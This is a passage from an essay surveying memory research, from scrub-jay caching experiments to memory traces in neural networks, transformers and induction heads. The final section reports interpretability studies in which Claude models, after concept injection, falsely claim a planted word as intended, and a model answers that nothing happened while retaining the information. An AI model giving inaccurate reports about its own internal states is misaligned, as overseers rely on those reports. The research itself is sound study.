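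The sixth step explains behaviour that looks like planning. In another experiment, researchers moved food that jays had hidden in tray A to tray B before the birds came back for it. After two such losses, the birds preferred to hide food in B. In the model, a bird that fails to find food in A becomes less likely to hide food there, so it doesn't need to imagine a future search to develop this preference.

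Brea and colleagues compared the model with 28 published experiments. When they simulated as many birds as the original experiments used, the simulations reproduced the most important statistical results about half the time. With ten times as many birds, this rose to 85 to 90 percent of the time. A second model, which replays past events before deciding where to hide food, did no better overall.

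The main weakness is that Brea and colleagues adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment. When they used the same settings for all 28, the model couldn't reproduce the large differences between experiments. Those differences may come from the season or something else that nobody measured. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence about real jays than it might seem.

### Whether the model explains memory away

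Brea and colleagues describe their simulated birds as "memory-augmented stimulus-response machines". They conclude that explaining the experiments doesn't require *mental time travel*, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. This seems right, but memory of the event is still part of the explanation. When Brea and colleagues removed the part of the model that stores what the bird hid, where and how long ago, the model did much worse on the memory experiments. Their model shows how a memory trace could guide a search, much as the wiring of the Sokoban network shows how it plans.

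The simulated bird also shows that recall doesn't require anticipation. It uses a trace of a three-day-old cricket to decide whether to search, but the trace affects that decision through a stored preference. The bird has no internal state that represents the taste of the cricket it might find.

A better reason to doubt that the jays recall an event is that a bird could store "there is a three-day-old cricket here" as a fact about the tray, and keep nothing else about hiding it. The bird would search the same way in either case, because the experiments test only information that is useful for finding food. A surprise test might distinguish the two. An experimenter could turn on a coloured light while the bird hides its food, and only later make finding food depend on which colour the light had been. If the bird learned this rule with other caches, then used the colour correctly the first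 time it was tested on the original cache, its trace would contain more than a fact about the tray.

### The 2025 reassessment

With only two trays, a bird that avoids one will probably search the other, whether or not it expects food there. Worsfold and colleagues therefore gave jays four trays and let them hide waxworms in one and pine nuts in another, leaving two empty. The birds returned after 4 or 76 hours, and in training they learned that the worms had rotted by 76 hours.

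After 4 hours, all four birds that completed the experiment went to the worm tray first, which would happen by chance once in 256 trials of the experiment. After 76 hours, only one of the four went to the nut tray first. Four more birds took only the 76-hour test. Of the eight birds that took it, three went to the nut tray first, two to the worm tray and three to an empty tray, which is close to what random choices would produce.

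Over the full 20 minutes, the birds on average searched most for worms after the short delay and for nuts after the long one, but this difference was far from statistically significant. It was significant when the researchers counted only targeted pokes with the beak, not broad sweeps. They suggest that pokes are better evidence that a bird expects to find a particular cache. That is plausible, but they ran many tests on four birds, so one positive result doesn't establish much.

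Worsfold and colleagues say their data add confidence in the earlier findings. The data support the claim that the birds remembered where they had hidden worms a few hours earlier, but give much weaker support to the claim that they remembered how long ago they had hidden them. The data aren't strong evidence against the earlier findings either, because in Brea and colleagues' simulations, groups of realistic size often missed the expected result even though every bird had the relevant memory.

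Seven of the 11 jays also failed to complete the experiment, often because they disliked the trays or had fixed habits about where to hide food. Boyle and Brown (2024) warn in *Why might animals remember?* against treating such failures as evidence that an animal lacks an ability. Gibbons, for example, once seemed worse than other apes at using sticks to reach food because their hands make it difficult to pick things up from the ground. When the task was at shoulder height, they did as well as the others.

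### How a brain could store the time of an event

Brea, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering the "when"*, ask how a memory could carry information about how long ago something happened. A *timestamp* code stores a fixed pattern, like the date on a letter. The brain has to compare that pattern with one for the present to work out the memory's age. In an *age* code, the trace changes over time. It might move from layer to layer, as in the earlier model, or lose connections, so that recalling an older event activates fewer neurons. A trace that fades in a regular way can therefore carry information about time, but the animal may not use this information to judge the memory's age.

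The researchers combined different ways of storing and reading such information and counted at least 288 possible systems. Two of these learned to do nearly as well as possible in a simulation with about 20,000 caching events and 1,000 hiding places.

They also propose tests that could rule out some of the systems. Suppose crickets are good only when fresh, and berries only when they have had time to ripen. One simple system stores the food and its age separately, adds a score for each, and searches if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To search correctly, it would need

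$$c+y>\theta,\quad b+o>\theta,\quad c+o<\theta,\quad b+y<\theta,$$

where $c$ and $b$ are the scores for crickets and berries, and $y$ and $o$ are the scores for young and old caches. The first two conditions require $c+b+y+o$ to be more than $2\theta$, while the last two require the same sum to be less than $2\theta$. No scores can satisfy both. An animal that learns this rule must therefore combine food and age in some other way, perhaps with separate neurons for young crickets and old crickets.

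Such tests can't distinguish between systems that provide the same information when the animal decides what to do. An animal whose brain compares a stored timestamp with the present can make exactly the same choices as one whose memory traces change as they age. To tell the two apart, researchers would probably need to record neural activity or interfere with the brain's timekeeping.

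## Memory inside trained networks

Researchers can record every activation in a trained network and change any of them. They first need to know where an earlier event could have left a trace.

| Where a trace can persist | How long it lasts | What kind of memory it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until someone trains the network again | Dispositions and stored facts |
| Recurrent state | Until a reset, in compressed form | A state held over a delay, and recall if enough detail survives |
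| A transformer's stored context | As long as the text stays in the context | A state held over a delay, and recall of particular parts of the text |
| An outside store, such as a file or database | Until someone deletes it | Stored facts and records of particular events |

The weights can also carry information about a particular text. If a model can recite a poem from its training data, its weights contain a trace of the poem, but probably not of the occasion when the model was trained on it.

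### Recalling a text or rereading it

Suppose someone tells a language model that the key is under the blue pot, talks about other things for a thousand words, and then asks where the key is. The sentence about the pot is still in the model's context, so answering may seem to require only retrieving it.

The mechanism is a little different. For each earlier token $j$, an attention head has stored two lists of numbers, a *key* $k_j$ for finding the token and a *value* $v_j$ for what the token can pass on. At the current token the head computes a third list, the *query* $q$, compares it with all the keys, and takes a weighted mix of the values:

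$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m}}.$$

If three earlier tokens have match scores $q \cdot k_j$ of 3, 1 and 1 (omitting a scaling constant), the first supplies about 79 percent of the mix. The head uses what the model computed when it processed those tokens, not the words themselves.

So a state that the sentence caused earlier helps to cause the answer, as Martin and Deutscher's account of remembering requires. If the operator deletes the stored keys and values, the model has to process the whole conversation again before it answers. It then rereads the sentence, and its answer depends only on traces of the second reading, much as Roger relearned the magic show from Lane. With the same weights and text, the second pass produces the same numbers as the first, apart from rounding. The answers will match too, so an observer can't tell from the model's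 behaviour whether it recalled the sentence or reread it.

The contents of the trace matter more. In a transformer's first layers, the stored values hold little more than the identity of each word, and using them is much like glancing back at a page. In later layers, they can hold conclusions the model reached about the text, and using those is more like remembering what one thought.

External storage also raises the question of whether a system is remembering or rereading. An agent that saves a note to a file and later loads it into its context is rereading, and a note written by somebody else would work just as well. A store that returns the agent's own earlier activations is closer to recall, like the metal boxes in Martin and Deutscher's story.

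### Blind agents that find their way

A recurrent network can't look back at its earlier inputs, so it can use only what its state retains from them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained such a network to walk to a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its start, in simulated copies of real houses. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It received the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading, but it could not see or feel walls. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

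In houses that were new to it, the agent reached the goal 95 percent of the time, and its paths were about 63 percent as efficient as the shortest ones. It spent most of its time following walls, but its paths were more efficient than those of a hand-written program that simply headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit. That program was only 46 percent efficient, even though the researchers gave it the direction to turn at each wall.

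When the researchers wiped the network's state before every step, it almost never reached the goal. Even detecting a collision takes some memory, because the input gives only the present position and the network has to compare it with the previous one. A probe predicted with 98 percent accuracy from the state whether the last move had hit something.

To find out how far back the useful information went, Wijmans and colleagues limited the network to its most recent inputs and varied how many it could use. Its performance improved up to about 1,000 inputs, which covered 89 metres of walking on average. Cutting off the memory might also have put the network into states that never occurred in training, which could explain part of the drop in performance. But agents trained from the start with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than the unrestricted agent, so older information seems to help.

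The researchers also trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest paths there and always reached the goal, but it never reached the goal in a new house. This agent stored its knowledge of the house in its weights, whereas an agent trained in many houses has to build its knowledge of each house in its recurrent state, which starts empty each time.

### What the blind agents' state contains

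Wijmans and colleagues trained a second network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final state. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5 percent for the trained agent and 12.5 percent for an untrained network, so training had taught the agent to store something about the layout. The plans were rough, though, and partly reflected what the second network had learned. When the agent had walked along one wall, the second network often drew another wall parallel to it, presumably because houses have corridors.

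A similar decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, with an average error of 1 metre. The error was 3.2 metres when the decoder received the state from a different episode, but this baseline is too easy to beat. The agent's present input includes its position relative to the start, which is enough to guess that 100 steps earlier it was somewhere between the start and its present position. A decoder that received only the present input would be a fairer comparison.

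This also affects the finding that the agent forgets its detours. In 62 percent of 216 sampled episodes, the agent made at least one loop back to roughly where it had been, and the loops averaged about 100 steps. The decoder was less accurate for positions on these loops than for others. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps what matters for reaching the goal and drops the rest. That may be right, but a decoder that partly guesses would also do worst on detours, because they are the hardest part of a route to guess.

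In their most informative experiment, the researchers copied the agent's final state, after it had reached the goal, into a second agent of the same design, which then had to make the same trip. They had trained the second agent to start from a transplanted state. Its paths were 85 percent as efficient as the shortest ones, about 13 percentage points better than those of second agents that started with an empty state or one from an untrained network. The memory therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over the first agent's 63 percent. The transplanted state helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. The second agent also skipped detours and crossed floor that the first had never walked on.

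A stored list of moves would not explain the shortcuts. But because the second agent had learned to use the transplanted state, its success shows only that the state contains the information in a usable form. The memory-length test shows that the first agent uses old information, but not that it uses a map. An experimenter could connect the two findings by editing a nonexistent wall into the first agent's state and checking whether the agent walks around it.

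For now, the evidence that the agent remembered the layout is better than the evidence that it remembered where it had been. The agent could keep a map of the house after losing track of the order in which it visited the rooms. For agents with a depth camera, the trained state produced better plans than an untrained one by one measure and worse plans by another. An agent that can see the next doorway probably has less need to store a map.

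### Mazes learned from a list of steps

A transformer can store partly worked-out results alongside its record of each event. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) reports this in three-layer transformers that learned to solve new mazes by *in-context learning*, which means using information in the context while the weights stay fixed. For each maze, the network received a list of steps from somebody else's exploration, each recording a place, an action, the next place and any reward. It then received its current place and had to choose the best action. During training, the researchers supplied the correct answers. In the test mazes each place had a new code, so the network couldn't have stored the layout of those codes in its weights.

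In one kind of maze, an open grid of 25 squares, the network did nearly as well as possible after the reward had appeared in the list once. A Q-learning program that trained repeatedly on the same list did much worse. When the list showed only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices.

Earlier researchers had concluded from similar behaviour that such networks plan. Fang and Rajan looked inside the network for signs of both standard methods, relying on values and planning a route. They also used a second kind of maze, with 127 places and branches that repeatedly split in two. If the network relied on values, a probe should have found a value for each place that rose towards the reward. In the branching mazes, the probe found one only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too close to guide a longer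 trip. If the network planned a route when it had to choose, it should have needed the recorded steps between its current place and the reward. It could still choose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to those steps at that moment.

In the grid, the network seems to work out coordinates for the places and then the direction of the reward. Probes could read both from its activations by the second layer. Blocking that layer's access to steps near the current place or the reward made the network's choices worse, but blocking the same access in the other two layers did not. Moving toward the reward is enough on an open grid. This strategy would presumably fail if a long wall were in the way, so adding one would be an easy test of the explanation.

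In the branching maze, the best action is to go back towards the entrance, except at the six places on the path from the entrance to the reward, where the best action is to take the left or the right branch. The network appears to find this path in advance by linking recorded steps, and to mark the steps on it. To choose a move, it searches for a marked step that involves its current place. If it finds one, it takes the action from that step. Otherwise it goes back.

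Suppose the left branch from the entrance A leads to B, and the reward lies to the right of B. The network marks the steps between A and B and between B and the reward. At A it finds a marked step and turns left. At C, on the other branch, it finds no marked step and goes back to A.

Fang and Rajan have two kinds of evidence for this. Probes could tell from a recorded step's activations whether that step lay on the path. They became accurate last for steps at a middle distance from the reward, where the network would have to link the most steps. The researchers also restricted which steps the network could use in its final layer. It still chose correctly when limited to steps involving its current place, or to only the on-path steps among these. It did worse when limited to steps off the path. A more direct test would be to erase the mark from one step and see whether the network turns back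 at that junction.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-free nor model-based. This is true if "model-based" means tracing a route at the moment of choice. But linking steps back from the reward also works out where actions lead, and the network can do this without knowing where it will start. In this respect, the network resembles the learner that mentally replays routes through a maze before it has to choose.

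The marks also make it harder to say that the network only rereads its list. The record of moving from A to B contains no information about a reward further on. When the network uses the mark, it uses something it computed about that step by combining the step with others.

### What models fail to reuse from training

Fang and Rajan's network had a record of every step in its context. A model trained on the same information has only its weights to draw on, and it may be unable to use that information for a new purpose. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this limitation with the behavior of rats that explored a maze without food and later used what they had learned to find food in it.

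Their simplest example is a model that has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". It can answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it will generally fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the sentence is in its context. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had earlier named this failure the *reversal curse*.

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. In one test, the data included full tables for many made-up codes and messages encoded with them, but for some codes, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. After training, the models could recite those codes' tables, and they could encode the missing symbols when the table was in the context. When it wasn't, they almost always failed to encode them.

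A person who can recite a code table can also use it, so saying that these models knew the code is a stretch. They had learned something closer to a habit of producing the table when given its name. People have similar gaps, since most of us find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards. But a person could recite the table and then look up the symbol. A language model that writes out its reasoning could presumably do the same, so the failure may matter less for current models than for the ones in this study.

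Retrieving past episodes helped. When the researchers put relevant training examples back into the context, the models did very well on the codes and on simple reversals. They also tested agents in mazes that each had 20 objects. The agents had practised going to 15 of these but had only passed the other five. Retrieval made the agents better at reaching those five, though still much worse than at reaching familiar goals.

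These results show what retrieval could achieve with a perfect search, because the researchers made sure the retrieved examples included a relevant one. Irrelevant examples hardly helped. The models also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When the researchers left out training documents that contained both a fact and its reversal, models with retrieval succeeded on only about 12 percent of new reversals.

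In the text tasks, the models processed the retrieved examples again, so they were rereading. In the reinforcement-learning version of the maze task, the store returned activations the agent had saved earlier, which is closer to recall. Earlier systems also used such stores. Alexander Pritzel and colleagues in 2017 and Samuel Ritter and colleagues in 2018 built agents that retrieved memories of earlier situations. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues improved a language model's answers by letting it look up Wikipedia articles, a method known as *retrieval-augmented generation*.

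### Heads that look up the next word

Transformers have a mechanism for retrieving what followed an earlier event in the context. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. If a text contains "lamp goat river" and later "goat" again, the head makes "river" more likely to come next.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared these heads with a model of how people recall lists. When people may recall a list in any order, remembering one word tends to bring back another that was near it, more often a later word than an earlier one. The *contextual maintenance and retrieval* model explains this by linking each word to a slowly changing context $t$:

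$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}.$$

$t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what word $i$ adds to the context, $\beta$ sets how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the context's size constant. With $\beta = 0.7$ and words that have nothing in common, $\rho$ is about 0.71. A word then contributes 0.7 to the context when it appears, 0.5 one word later and 0.36 two words later. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts, so the context that one of them brings back also resembles the contexts of the others.

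Some induction heads work in a similar way. One head finds the earlier position of the current word, and another uses that position to find the word that came next. Ji-An and colleagues fitted the memory model to attention heads in 12 language models. For the top 20 induction heads, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable settings. Removing the 10 percent of heads that fitted best usually made a model worse at using earlier text to predict later words, and did more harm than removing random heads. Ji-An and colleagues warn that some other property of these heads may be responsible for the harm.

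An attention head can attend to several neighbours of a word without the model being likely to produce them. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights a list of 500 random words, then repeated one from the middle. The versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma trained to follow instructions favoured the word that had come right after it in the list, but not the repeated word's other neighbours. This pattern is more like reciting a list in order than like human free recall. Llama showed hardly any preference.

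Bajaj and colleagues also asked models to repeat lists of 14 letters in order. The unmodified instruction-trained Llama model had a 98 percent chance of following one letter with the correct next one. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 28 percent, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 90 percent. So induction heads help the model retrieve an earlier item based on its place in the text. This is recall in the limited sense used here, and it only partly resembles human memory.

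### The planted word

A stored context can also contain traces of what a model was about to say. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use such traces. Lindsey planted a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", as a model's reply, and the model then disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the conversation but added a pattern for the concept of bread to the model's activations before the planted word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had intended to say.

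Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and unrelated words, with randomly chosen concepts as a control. The effect appeared only when the matching concept was present before the planted word. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in some other models. Lindsey's figure of about 20 percent comes from a different test, in which the same two models had to notice and name an "injected thought". In 100 trials of that test without an injected thought, the production models never reported one.

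The words of the conversation were the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended on something in its stored activations beyond the words themselves. This is evidence of recall. The model was relying on a real trace of an earlier state, but its statement that it had meant to say "bread" was false, because the word came from Lindsey rather than from that state.

It is less clear that the model treats the trace as an intention. The injected concept may simply make "bread" seem to fit the conversation, and the model may accept any word that fits. To test this, an experimenter could plant the word in another speaker's turn and ask whether that speaker had meant it. If the injection changed this answer just as much, the model would be judging how well the word fits, not what it had intended. Lindsey says the results are compatible with many mechanisms.

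*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists replications of the injected-thought test but not of the planted-word test. One of them, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. The models tended to name common, concrete concepts instead. This would be a weak kind of recall, because the trace affects the answer but little of its content appears there.

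Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closer to the planted-word test. They injected a concept while an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same in every run, so only the stored context could carry the information. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When they gave the model a document explaining how it might detect an injection, the probability was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

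Some of this effect may come from general uncertainty. The injection also changed answers to unrelated questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it changed those answers more than the answers about injection. In a larger Llama model, the explanatory document made detection less accurate.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got better evidence by asking the model which of nine concepts they had injected. With the most favourable prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". General uncertainty wouldn't produce the right concept so often. The researchers read these answers from a layer just before the end of the network, because the information was weaker in the final output. A model can therefore retain detailed information about an earlier state and still answer that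 nothing happened.
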